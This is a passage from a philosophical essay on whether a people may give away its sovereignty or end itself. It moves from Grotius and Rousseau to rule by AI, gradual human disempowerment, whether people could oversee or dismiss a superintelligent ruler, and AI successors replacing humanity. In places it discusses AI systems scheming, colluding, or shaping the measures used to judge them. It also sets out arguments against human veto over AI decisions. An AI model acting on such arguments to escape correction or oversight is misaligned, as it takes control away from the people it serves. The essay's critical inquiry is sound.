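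Every child is born under laws she did not make, and most inherit a share of the public debt. Rousseau can answer that in a free state she will one day be able to vote on these laws. He also treats living in a free state as consent to its government, but he does not extend this to other states, where family, property or having nowhere else to go may keep a person against his will. David Hume was scornful of this kind of consent, comparing it to that of a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

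Rousseau's argument would be somewhat weaker if the republic gave every eighteen-year-old a ticket to a neighbouring country that would welcome her, because she could then refuse the ruler for herself. But she would have to leave home to do it, and those who stayed still could not change their government.

### People who owe their existence to the vote

Someone might also defend the transfer by pointing out that it affects who is born. A new ruler changes where people work and live, whom they meet and when they have children. After some decades, nearly everyone born in the republic would never have existed if the vote had gone the other way, so they could not say that the vote had made them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

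Grotius gives a similar explanation for why the ancient law of war let captors keep their captives' children as slaves. If the captors had used their full right to kill the mothers, the children would not have been born. He did not think this custom bound anyone's conscience, since he held that a child of captives did no wrong by running away. Most of us would go further and say that the captor never had any right over the child, even though she owed her life to his restraint.

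The republic's grandchildren can give the same answer. Rousseau's complaint is that somebody else disposed of what belongs to them, not that the transfer leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person can complain that somebody else disposed of what belongs to her even if the same act led to her birth.

But she has to be born to have it, and in the childless republic nobody grows up to ask what right her grandparents had to decide for her. By Rousseau's argument, the arrangement has no obvious victim there, because everyone who lives under it had a say in it.

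One could reply that the victims are the people who would have been born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the common assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. If they are right, the childless republic may harm far more people than any tyrant has. But a couple who stop at two children would then seem to harm a third. Perhaps the couple's freedom outweighs that harm, but then it is unclear why millions of couples would not be equally free to make the same choice.

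### Four votes

Suppose a republic has ten million adults. If its population is steady and everybody lives to eighty, it also has about three million children under eighteen. The adults vote on four proposals, and each passes by six million votes to four million.

| Proposal | Living people overridden | People born later and overridden | Does the people end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perpetual ruler | 4 million dissenters and 3 million children | All of them, about 160,000 a year | No for Grotius, yes for Rousseau |
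| Death for everyone | 4 million dissenters and 3 million children | None | Yes, at once |
| A ban on births | 4 million dissenters and 3 million children, though the old lose less | None, if everyone obeys | Yes, within a lifetime, unless later voters repeal the ban |
| Childlessness for those who want it | None | None | No, unless almost everyone wants it |

The perpetual ruler overrides the most people in the long run. After thirty-one years, more than half of the adults would have had no vote. After a century, the ruler would have governed about sixteen million people born after the vote, which is more than the whole population when the vote was held.

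The vote for death overrides no one in the future, but carrying it out would kill seven million people who had not agreed to die, for the sake of six million who had. If those six million had a right to end their own lives, they did not need a vote to do so. The vote adds only a claim to end the others' lives too. If only the six million died, the rest could go on as a smaller people.

Even Hobbes would have rejected that claim. He thought that a minority must accept the sovereign whom the majority chooses, but also that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him. Rousseau argued that a state may ask its citizens to risk their lives, because they formed it to preserve themselves and preservation sometimes carries risks. That argument can't justify a plan to kill everybody, since such a plan would preserve nobody.

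On Grotius's more general account, a majority can bind the rest of a society in the matters for which its members formed it. He reasoned that members must have some way of settling their business, and that it would be unfair for the few to rule the many. The purposes of a society include taxes and defence, but plainly not killing its members. It is harder to say whether they include choosing a perpetual ruler. Grotius could argue that every society needs some government, so choosing one is ordinary business, even if the choice is permanent.

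Rousseau would disagree. He writes in *That Sovereignty Is Indivisible* that a will belongs either to the whole people or to only a part of it. A will can belong to the whole without being unanimous, as long as every vote is counted. When six million citizens outvote four million on a tax, he can say the vote revealed what the people as a whole wants. But a common will cannot include a wish to stop having a common will, so six million who vote for a master are only a part of the people, trying to bind the rest. That fits his remark that a people may dissolve itself if all its citizens agree.

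The ban on births is the least clear of the four cases, because nobody dies early and the republic still governs itself. Of the four million dissenters, about 1.7 million are under forty-five, and most of these might have had children. Older dissenters lose the prospect of grandchildren, or of anyone to follow them. The children have the strongest complaint, since they had no vote and will grow up forbidden to start families. Rousseau's argument applies to them as it does to children under a perpetual ruler. If people disobeyed the ban, enforcing it would require forced contraception or abortion, which would wrong those subjected to it even if the ban had passed unanimously.

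Still, these children could undo the ban. Eighteen years after the vote, all three million would be adults, and about as many of the original voters would have died. Assuming the deaths were spread evenly across both sides and no one had changed sides, the ban would be repealed if about three-quarters of the new voters opposed it. All of them would still be young enough to have children. The people would have remained sovereign in the meantime, despite a law meant to end it, whereas under a perpetual ruler it would not.

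People who choose not to have children override no one, and the vote gives nobody a freedom they lacked before. If the six million had no children and the other four million had enough to replace themselves, the population would fall over a lifetime from about thirteen million to about five million. It would then stay level if the next generation also replaced itself. On Grotius's account, it would be the same people throughout.

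A people could also die out through private choices of this kind without ever voting on it. South Korea's total fertility rate in 2023 was about 0.72 children per woman. If that rate lasted, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. Koreans have not decided as a people to shrink, so a dissenter has no decision to challenge in court.

### Handing over the north

The four million who voted against the ruler might all live in the north. If so, could the majority keep the south free and hand over the north, perhaps in exchange for peace?

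Grotius takes up this question in *On secondary acquisition of property by the act of man* (Neff's edition, 2013). The chapter opens with the rule that owners may transfer their property in whole or in part. But Grotius says that a people, even if it owns its sovereignty, may alienate sovereignty over a part of itself only if that part also consents. A surgeon may cut off a limb to save a body because the limb has no life apart from the body, whereas the parts of a state joined it by agreement. The state's right over them therefore depends on what they can have meant to give it, and they can hardly have meant to let the other parts give them to a stranger.

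France did something similar in 1871 when, after losing a war, it ceded Alsace and part of Lorraine to the new German Empire. The deputies from the ceded districts protested that a pact disposing of them without their consent was void, which was nearly Grotius's rule. The National Assembly approved the peace by 546 votes to 107.

The rule has an odd result when combined with Grotius's view that a whole people may give itself a master. Four million northerners can stop the majority from handing over the north alone, but not from handing over the whole country. Grotius could explain this by saying that the northerners agreed to stay united with the southerners, and a ruler of the whole country leaves that union intact. But a northerner would have the same ruler either way, so the explanation might not be much comfort.

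His reason for the rule also applies to individuals, though he did not extend it to them. If a state's power over a province depends on what the province's people can have meant to give it, its power over a single member depends on what she can have meant to give it. Nobody who joins others to live under common laws can have meant to let them kill her. It is less certain that she must have meant to keep them from banning births, since some societies, such as the Shakers, expected every member to give up having children. But the Shakers asked people to join as adults, and anyone could leave.

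### Is an ending wrong if it wrongs nobody?

So far, the case against ending a people has depended on finding someone whom the decision overrides. Several philosophers think that an ending can be wrong even if it overrides nobody. Most of them write about humanity as a whole, so suppose for now that the ten million are the last humans on earth.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that ethics needed a new principle because technology had given people power over the distant future. Older ethics dealt mainly with people who are alive at the same time and can make claims on one another. Jonas wanted us to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. In the book that grew out of this work, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he says that we can argue about an individual's right to commit suicide, but that humanity has no such right. On his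 view, no generation may choose for mankind the short and glorious life that Achilles could choose for himself.

Jonas based this on a duty to the idea of the human being, which he thought requires that creatures who can take responsibility for what they do continue to exist. He did not base it on the rights of the unborn, because he agreed that they have no rights until they exist. He admitted that the duty was hard to justify, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. He also argued that we cannot presume future people's consent to their own non-existence, but this adds little, since if the plan succeeds, no one will exist whose consent was missing.

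Kant's charge that suicide removes morality from the world fits Marta poorly, because her sister and neighbours will go on making moral choices after she dies. The charge would be true of the last generation of humans if no other creature anywhere can make such choices. Jonas therefore has some reason to treat humanity more strictly than a single person. But his argument is convincing only to someone who thinks the existence of moral beings matters apart from what it does for them or for anyone else.

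*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, and the other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo (2024) explains that Frick sees humanity as like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture in this respect, and thinks anyone who responds properly to its value will be disposed to make sure it survives.

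Frick's reason has an advantage over the appeal to happy lives because it explains why it would be a loss if the last ten million had no children, without implying that every couple should have as many happy children as they can. Counting happiness also gives an awkward answer when a people must choose between living under a master and coming to an end. Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia. If only the sum counts, a thousand years of barely tolerable life under a perpetual ruler could be better than a century of freedom followed by a peaceful end.

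Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend humanity's survival on related grounds. They hold that human beings, taken together, have an absolute value of their own, so the universe would lose something if they died out. They also report an exchange between the philosophers Kraut and Murphy. Kraut argues that we should keep humanity going indefinitely because human life can contain such great benefits. Murphy answers that these benefits cannot give us a reason to perpetuate human life. A good meal is a reason to feed a hungry guest, but not to create another hungry guest. Frick can accept this answer because he does not say that we continue humanity as a favour to those who will be born.

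It is less clear how much his reason requires. Humanity will end some day whatever we do, and James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), doubted that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, whether that happens sooner or later. A thing's value also doesn't always give anyone a duty to continue it. When Marie Smith Jones died in Alaska in 2008, the Eyak language lost its last native speaker. Many people thought this a loss, but few would say that somebody should have forced her children to learn Eyak.

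In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how people who are already alive would react to knowing that humanity will end. In one case, we live out our normal lives, but everyone else dies in a disaster thirty days after our own death. In the other, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, human beings have become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks most of us would be dismayed in both cases and would lose confidence in the worth of much that we do. Cancer research might not seem worth starting if its results would come too late to help anyone, and a historian or a composer might also find it hard to go on. He concludes that what we value in our own lives depends, much more than we usually notice, on other people living after us.

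Susan Wolf, commenting in the same book, wondered whether the last generation would have good reason to despair. We know that humanity will not last for ever and we still write songs, so it is not obvious why an earlier end should make singing pointless. Her doubt seems more convincing for some activities than for others. People can enjoy music and look after their friends however few years are left, but a forester who plants oaks needs people to be alive in two hundred years.

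If Scheffler is right, members of a childless generation make their own lives worse. That loss falls on people who exist, and those who did not choose it, such as the three million children under a ban on births, have a serious grievance. But people may accept a worse life for themselves. Scheffler gives the ten million a strong reason not to end humanity, but he does not show that they would wrong anybody if they all freely chose to.

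Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues for that last conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if some person could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. Only the last two count for a contractualist, because they happen to somebody, who can object to them.

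On this theory, the vote for death is terribly wrong, and the ban on births wrongs everyone it coerces or drives to despair. The dismay Scheffler describes counts here as a harm to the living. But if the last generation chose to have no children and was content with that, nobody could reasonably object.

Critics will say that this leaves out the main thing. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. A contractualist who counts only what happens to existing people cannot agree, since the second war adds only the deaths of the last 1 per cent. People's responses to Parfit's example are a fair guide to whether they will accept Finneron-Burns's conclusion.

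### One people among others

When the childless republic dies out, a people ends but humanity does not, because eight billion other human beings remain. Philosophers who discuss extinction are not always clear about the difference. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns notes that they use the word in many ways and do not seem to agree on what it means.

If Jonas means the species, his principle is no objection to the ten million, because there will be plenty of responsible beings after them. But he also says that the human life we preserve must be genuine. If people who can never again govern themselves do not live a genuinely human life, his principle counts against giving the whole world a perpetual ruler. It is hard to know how far to press this, because most people in history have lived under rulers they could not remove, and it would be insulting to say their lives were not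 genuinely human.

Frick's argument extends more easily to a single people, since cultures are among the things that people value for their own sake. But a people, as a political body, is not the same as a culture. If the ten million taught their songs and language to foreigners, much of what was valuable might survive them. Rousseau might say that the value lies in the self-governing body, and that this body ends when the citizens accept a master, even if they keep their culture.

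Scheffler's argument is weaker for one people among many, because the republic's cancer researchers could still help foreigners and its oaks would still give someone shade. Fewer of its citizens' activities would become pointless, though reforming their constitution for the benefit of later citizens would be one. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes conservatism among the reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view of this kind, on which we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. This would give outsiders, too, a reason to regret the end of a particular people, but it would hardly entitle them to prevent it.

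### If everyone agrees

Suppose that all ten million adults want no more children, and that nobody suffers because of it. The three million children cannot consent yet. Grotius says in his chapter on transfers that an act of will must be the act of a rational will, and a five-year-old cannot make a rational decision about the future of a people. So the adults may decide only for themselves, and each child must be free to have a family later.

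Eighteen years after a people stops having children, every member is an adult who has been able to accept or reject the plan, so it can have everyone's consent. Rousseau demanded that each generation have this choice under an absolute government. A perpetual ruler can never fully meet that demand, because there will always be another generation that has not yet answered.

Nobody in this republic takes her own life, either. Objections to suicide based on who owns a life, or on a duty not to destroy oneself, do not apply to a woman who dies childless at eighty. In this respect the end of the people is easier to defend than Marta's gift of her heart, which shortened her life by forty years.

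The consent of the youngest is the weakest part of the plan. A girl who turns eighteen as the last schools are closing may hesitate to have a child who would grow up without playmates, even if she would gladly have had one in an ordinary country. When she is sixty, nobody will be younger than she is, and people or machines will have to look after her. The older citizens would have to leave her a real alternative, perhaps by keeping some schools open or helping her settle abroad. Otherwise her consent may be no freer than that of Hume's man, who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

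If she has such an alternative, unanimity removes the objection that a majority disposed of people who never gave it that power. That objection applied to the perpetual ruler and to the votes for death and for a ban on births. Rousseau's argument about children still rules out the transfer, however many people vote for it, but it doesn't apply to an ending in which nobody comes later. The survivor arguments also count only against the transfer, since no one in the childless republic has to live under a master. Finneron-Burns's contractualism allows the ending too.

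Frick's argument does not depend on anybody's refusal, so unanimity does not answer it. Nor does unanimity answer the claims that we should maximize happy lives and that possible people are harmed by never existing. All three are objections to extinction rather than to transfer, unless the ruler also reduces the number or happiness of those who live. The objections are fairly weak if the ten million are one people among many, because foreigners can carry on humanity and could have more children. They are much stronger if the ten million are the last human beings, in which case Jonas's absolute prohibition also applies.

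Anyone who accepts that prohibition must say that ten million people each exercised a right and together did something forbidden. This is possible, just as each member of a village fire brigade may be free to resign even though it would be wrong for all of them to resign on the same night. But the village can pay somebody to stay. If no payment could persuade any of the last ten million to have a child, humanity could continue only if some women bore children against their will. Those women would have as good a reason to object as the dissenters had to object to the ban.

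## Rule by AI over a living people

A people under AI rule can go on having children, and each new generation then grows up under a ruler it did not choose. This objection does not apply to the childless republic. Supporters of AI rule have to say what could make up for that lack of choice. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handoff to AI systems, the obvious modern candidate for the transfer that Grotius defended.

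### The case for a better ruler

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to outdo humans in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, but developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start, so an AI system might have far more of both. Competence matters because superintelligence would bring new problems, such as how to divide up the resources of space before rivals waste them on competing. Speed matters because some threats might develop too fast for humans to respond.

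The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be willing to change their values for good reasons instead of fixing today's values forever. They should be vastly more intelligent than humans. They should also have done well in smaller matters, such as running a company, and for a time humans should make the big decisions in consultation with them.

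All six conditions concern the ruler, and none requires the people to agree. The essay does describe ways people might agree, such as a deal between factions that each expect the AI systems to side with them. It also points out that even a gradual handoff would involve definite decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. A people could vote on these decisions.

Even if an AI system met all six conditions, it would not yet have a right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Marta's doctor may know that she should give up smoking, but he isn't entitled to take away her cigarettes. Grotius would agree. A better ruler gives a people a reason to grant it sovereignty, as the Samnite army gave Capua a reason to grant sovereignty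 to Rome, but the people still has to make the grant.

Bentham's Bulldog offers several replies to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise humans, one of which is that most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power in human hands might exclude far more beings than handoff would. If AI systems could vote, they might soon outnumber us and decide most things by ordinary majorities. Whether that would transfer the people's sovereignty depends on whether AI voters can be members of the people.

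Another reply is that taking part in politics may be valuable only for the decisions it leads to. We don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments researchers should develop. The essay adds that the benefits could outweigh any loss, because good AI decisions might help billions of digital minds for every human who loses a say. But if only results count, an AI system that seized power and ruled superbly would have as good a claim to rule as one the people chose. And if the benefits merely outweigh the wrong of disenfranchising people, those people have still been wronged.

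The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This may not transfer any people's sovereignty. The citizens of the first republic have never governed other galaxies, so they would give up a chance to expand but continue to govern themselves. By Vattel's test they would still be a state. The compromise would be difficult to enforce, however. If the AI systems could take over the solar system at any time, humans would hold it much as Capua held its senate after 343 BC, only for as long as a stronger power did not intervene.

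### Losing control and losing everyone

Opponents of AI succession have begun to distinguish two views that its supporters may hold. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe with AI systems and no humans could still be good, perhaps better than ours, because AI systems could have experiences that matter.

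People who hold the first view have a reason to favour a handoff, which at most transfers a people's sovereignty, while those who hold the second can accept replacement, which ends both the people and their sovereignty. The two views do not match these preferences exactly, because someone can think that AI experiences would matter and still want humans to exist too.

Control successionism also varies in strength. Its mildest form is only the claim that some institutions would work better if AI systems ran them, and a people could arrange that by ordinary legislation. In its strongest form, AI systems acting on their own wishes would steer people's private lives as well as their politics. Grotius never defended anything like that, since his king's subjects keep their personal liberty. An AI system that also chose a citizen's job and husband would be her master, just as Marta's buyer would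 be hers, and the survivor arguments against slavery would apply to each citizen separately.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and who expected an AI "God", which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. The envoys from Capua reasoned similarly when they gave their city to Rome. But Capua asked Rome for protection from the Samnites, a separate power whose existence it could not prevent, whereas the AI ruler and the danger come from the same technology. A people that isn't yet in danger might be able to refuse that technology and so avoid both, though the man Teslo spoke to thought it was too late to stop.

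### Representatives, children and grandchildren

Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff with several arrangements that most people accept, such as handing power to elected representatives. Voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election without giving a reason, so electing them is a delegation, at least on the weaker version of Rousseau's test. Handoff would resemble it only if people could also dismiss the AI system.

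The essay argues against letting humans veto a superintelligent AI's decisions, which it compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. This is a good reason not to interfere with single moves, but a weaker reason against being able to dismiss the player. If Carlsen were playing for Marta, with her money, she would be foolish to choose his moves, but she might reasonably want to be able to stop the match. The rules of chess also define winning, whereas a people partly decides for itself what it wants, for instance whether it prefers higher wages or longer holidays.

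Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees, writing that if handoff comes early, there should ideally be a legal process for humans to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. An early handoff with such a process would be a delegation of power.

The essay also points out that few people object to children having no vote. The law withholds the vote until they are old enough to use it, which is neither a delegation nor a transfer, because children have not given their votes to anybody. If adults are to superintelligent AI as children are to adults, they will never outgrow that position, since the AI systems will probably improve faster than they do. We sometimes put adults under guardianship, but we do it because they can no longer manage their own affairs, not merely because somebody else could manage them better.

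Handoff to an AI system is unlike leaving the future to later generations, though their values will differ from ours and nobody thinks we should lock in our own to prevent this. A people lasts through its generations, like Grotius's river, without any transfer of sovereignty. The young join the old as members of the same people and share power with them for decades. Under handoff, an AI system would take over from citizens who are still alive, and their children would never have any of that power. The comparison would be closer if the AI systems were themselves the people's next generation, but whether they are is a separate question from whether they would rule well.

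Finally, a chief executive might hand over to a more competent successor even if they disagreed about some things. She can hand over her office, but she has no right to give away the company, which belongs to its shareholders. They gave her the office and can take it from her successor, so both executives hold delegated power.

None of these comparisons involves giving away a right forever. A closer precedent for a people doing that is the Cappadocians, who asked Rome for a king when they could have had their freedom.

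### From advice to irrevocable rule

Most forms of AI government lie somewhere between asking a machine for advice and obeying it forever. Rousseau's test places them by whether the people is still free to oppose the ruler. Grotius's test places them by whether the AI system governs as the head of this people, so that power would return to the people if the system stopped ruling.

| Arrangement | Can the people still oppose it? | Where would power go if the AI system stopped ruling? | What is it? |
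|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and officials decide | Yes, by ignoring the advice | It never left the people | Advice |
| AI has the final say on the currency, under a law that parliament can repeal | Yes, by repealing the law | Back to parliament | Delegation of one power |
| AI runs every ministry until voters dismiss it | Yes, at each vote | Back to the voters | Delegation |
| AI makes nearly all decisions, but a convention can remove it | Yes, with some effort | Back to the people | Delegation, if the convention can really meet |
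| The same, but nobody could govern without the AI | Only in law | To a people that could hardly use it | Delegation in law, rule in practice |
| AI rules for ever as head of this people | No | To this people, if it still has institutions of its own | Transfer for Grotius, the people's end for Rousseau |
| A society of AI systems rules the people as a province | No | To that society, which could appoint another governor | The end of a state, even for Grotius |

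Marshall (2026) warns in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions could soon be "transferred from humans to machines". This could describe any row except the first, since giving a machine decisions to make does not always give it the right to make them.

Rule for a fixed term is harder to classify. In an emergency, the Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Grotius thought a dictator was sovereign during his term because nobody could overrule him. Rousseau thought a dictator could suspend the laws but not make new ones, so the people's sovereignty was only dormant. As Rost recounts, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. About four centuries later, Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

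Rost thinks the early dictators gave up power because their advantage over everyone else was limited, they lived among people who expected them to step down, and they would have suffered if they had refused. A legal time limit on an AI system's rule is not enough by itself, because somebody would have to be able to stop the system if it went on governing after its term ended.

### The quarrel of November 2026

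In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued publicly about giving power to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The report cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, as well as his view that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. A spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

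Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei also said that Axios's report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and he accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and that this resembles Amodei's stated position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that Amodei did not address his earlier comments, though Castro says Amodei pointed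 to his past essays and interviews calling for democratic oversight.

So none of these three executives was publicly defending an irrevocable transfer. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but Rousseau would have asked instead whether the people could take the power back. If they could, he was willing to let them delegate even the decision to go to war. By his standard, giving an AI system a small task irrevocably would be more worrying than giving it a large one that voters could reassign next year.

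Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines. This is a sound objection to any claim that the companies could transfer a people's sovereignty. They don't hold it, so they cannot give it away, just as a letting agent cannot sell a landlord's house.

But a people might lose its power without anybody claiming to give it away. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said at Harvard in October that the AI industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

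### Rule that nobody decided on

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system schemes or seizes power. In its scenario, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to word them, then what the existing law means. A state that relies on slower human officials falls behind its rivals. Companies face the same pressure, and those that profit from AI use their wealth to influence policy. Each step may be sensible. In the end people still vote and nominally hold sovereignty, but their votes have little effect on what happens.

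The paper argues from incentives and historical parallels, which makes it better evidence that this could happen than that it will. A country with working elections could arguably change course whenever its voters want to, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce one another, so a people might try to protect its economy through a state it was also losing control of. They suggest measuring how much influence humans still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. But they think limits on AI would mostly delay the loss of control, because people have more reason to get around a limit the more they lose by obeying it.

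Suppose this happens to a third republic, which never votes on AI rule. On Grotius's account, nothing has been transferred, because nobody granted anything. The people still has its right, as an occupied people does. Perhaps it could lose the right by not using it, since Grotius thought that long silence can amount to giving something up. But he required that the silent party know what is happening and be free to object. The citizens might not notice a change that was slow and complicated, and by the time they did, they might no longer be free to object.

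The story fits Rousseau's view that every government works constantly against the sovereign people and will eventually overpower it, as old age destroys the body. Once this happens, he believed, the social compact is broken, and citizens can be forced to obey but have no duty to. If a people exists by deciding things together, it can end by neglecting to do so, as well as by promising to obey. Nobody could say on which day the citizens of the third republic ceased to be a people, because no vote or document would record it.

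### Could the people judge its ruler?

A right to dismiss a ruler is of little use to people who can't tell how well it is ruling. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Oversight of central banks, for example, depends on this. Legislators know less about money than the bankers do, but with the help of their own economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so legislators can still replace the head of a secretive bank. With a superintelligent ruler, every check would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it, and if they lost that ability, all the checks would weaken at once.

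Better tools might let people see an AI system's reasoning without enabling them to follow it. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read, but a patient reader can understand it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

We often judge experts by results instead. Marta doesn't need to understand dentistry to know whether her tooth still hurts. Rost accepts that a good record can support a claim to authority, but doubts that people could assess a superintelligent ruler's record. The ruler might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. This worry seems weaker for hunger, which people would notice, than for changes in what they want. They might gradually stop wanting things their grandparents had fought for without noticing the change.

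Rost considers the objection that drawing the tests from democratic and republican theory fixed the result in advance. Rost replies that existing institutions do not all fail the same tests. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while emergency powers are harder to reverse than they should be. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that everyone has to accept the tests. Grotius did not even want subjects to judge their king, so a great difference in ability would not by itself invalidate the kind of transfer he defended. But calling the arrangement a delegation would be misleading, because the people could no longer supervise their delegate.

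Limiting AI's capabilities is one way to keep AI rulers comparable to the people they rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman give human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AI systems with immense cognitive superiority. A people that accepted the limit would keep a ruler it could judge, but would give up much of the competence and speed that were supposed to justify AI rule.

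A people might also have several AI systems check one another. Rost examines only a single ruler and allows that several could change the result. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, while human and AI investigators look for collusion. The human investigators would still find it hard to understand what they were investigating.

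### A ruler that need not die

Grotius's best evidence that a people survives under a king was that power returns to it when the royal family dies out. The death of a single king also sometimes gave his subjects a chance to bargain. When the Polish nobles elected a French prince in 1573, they drew up articles for him to accept, one of which released them from obedience if he broke the terms. An AI system can move to new machines when the old ones wear out, so it might never leave a vacancy that returned power to its subjects or let them bargain.

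A people could limit its grant of power to an AI by setting an end date or naming one particular model. Companies often replace their AI models within months, and power could return to the people when the named model was retired. Without such a clause, someone would have to decide whether an upgraded system was still the ruler the people had chosen or a successor the old system had no right to appoint.

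Bentham's Bulldog asks for a willingness to change values, which makes this harder. A ruler that reflects for fifty years could end up with aims that nobody in the republic would have voted for, without any successor taking over. Bentham's Bulldog even expects humans to oppose some of the ruler's most important decisions. Rousseau said that a people cannot promise to want whatever a man will want tomorrow, and the ruler's supporters are counting on its wishes to change. They can answer, correctly, that the people's own values would have drifted anyway, but the drifted values would still be the people's.

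Power can also return only to a people that still exists. An AI system might leave the republic's assembly in place, as Rome at first left Capua's senate, but give it nothing to do because the system does everything better. After a century, the citizens might still have a parliament but no longer know how to pass a budget. To keep a return of power possible, the people would have to go on governing something in the meantime, even if they did it badly.

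### A ruler that does not need its subjects

In Barbeyrac's account, a people's tacit right to take power back from an abusive ruler does not depend on the ruler's death. In the past, a people could often enforce this right because rulers needed their people. James II lost the English throne in 1688 partly because senior officers in his army defected to William of Orange.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why this kind of protection might disappear. States have depended on their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police, and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security services, and they can refuse an order or let a rebellion succeed. AI systems could pay for the state through their work, do the policing, and predict unrest early enough to prevent it. If the state then supported its citizens out of AI profits, they would depend on it when it no longer needed their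 taxes or labor.

Such a state has been compared to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. But Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969, although it was a democracy already and still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive easy money. It doesn't show whether they could survive if the state also no longer needed human soldiers and officials.

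Grotius relied on the same dependence when he said that a king of a single nation would have to be out of his mind to destroy it. A king without subjects has no taxes, no army and nobody to rule. An AI ruler that could supply everything it needed would lack that reason to spare its people, so their safety would depend on its having other reasons, such as the virtue Bentham's Bulldog hopes for.

None of this cancels the tacit right. But Rost points out that a formal power to override a ruler does not prevent domination if nobody can use it in practice. Rost leaves open the possibility that an AI system might still give power back because it saw good reason to accept correction. The people would then be relying on their ruler's good character, although Barbeyrac's right was meant for rulers who turn out badly. To make that right usable, the first republic would have to keep control of something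 from the start, perhaps the power stations or a human army.

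## AI successors when no human beings are left

A ruler that does not need its subjects could also continue without them. If AI systems replaced humanity, no humans would be left to object to being ruled. Many people who would welcome this replacement deny that it would be a death. They say the AI systems would be our heirs, or our children, or would still be us.

The roboticist Hans Moravec has described succession by robots as inheritance, usurpation and continuation. He titled a 1994 work *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

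The descriptions of AI successors as a people's heirs, children and continuation do not fit together well. Heirs and children are distinct from the people they inherit or descend from, so only a continuation would mean that a people had survived in the AI systems themselves.

### Heirs

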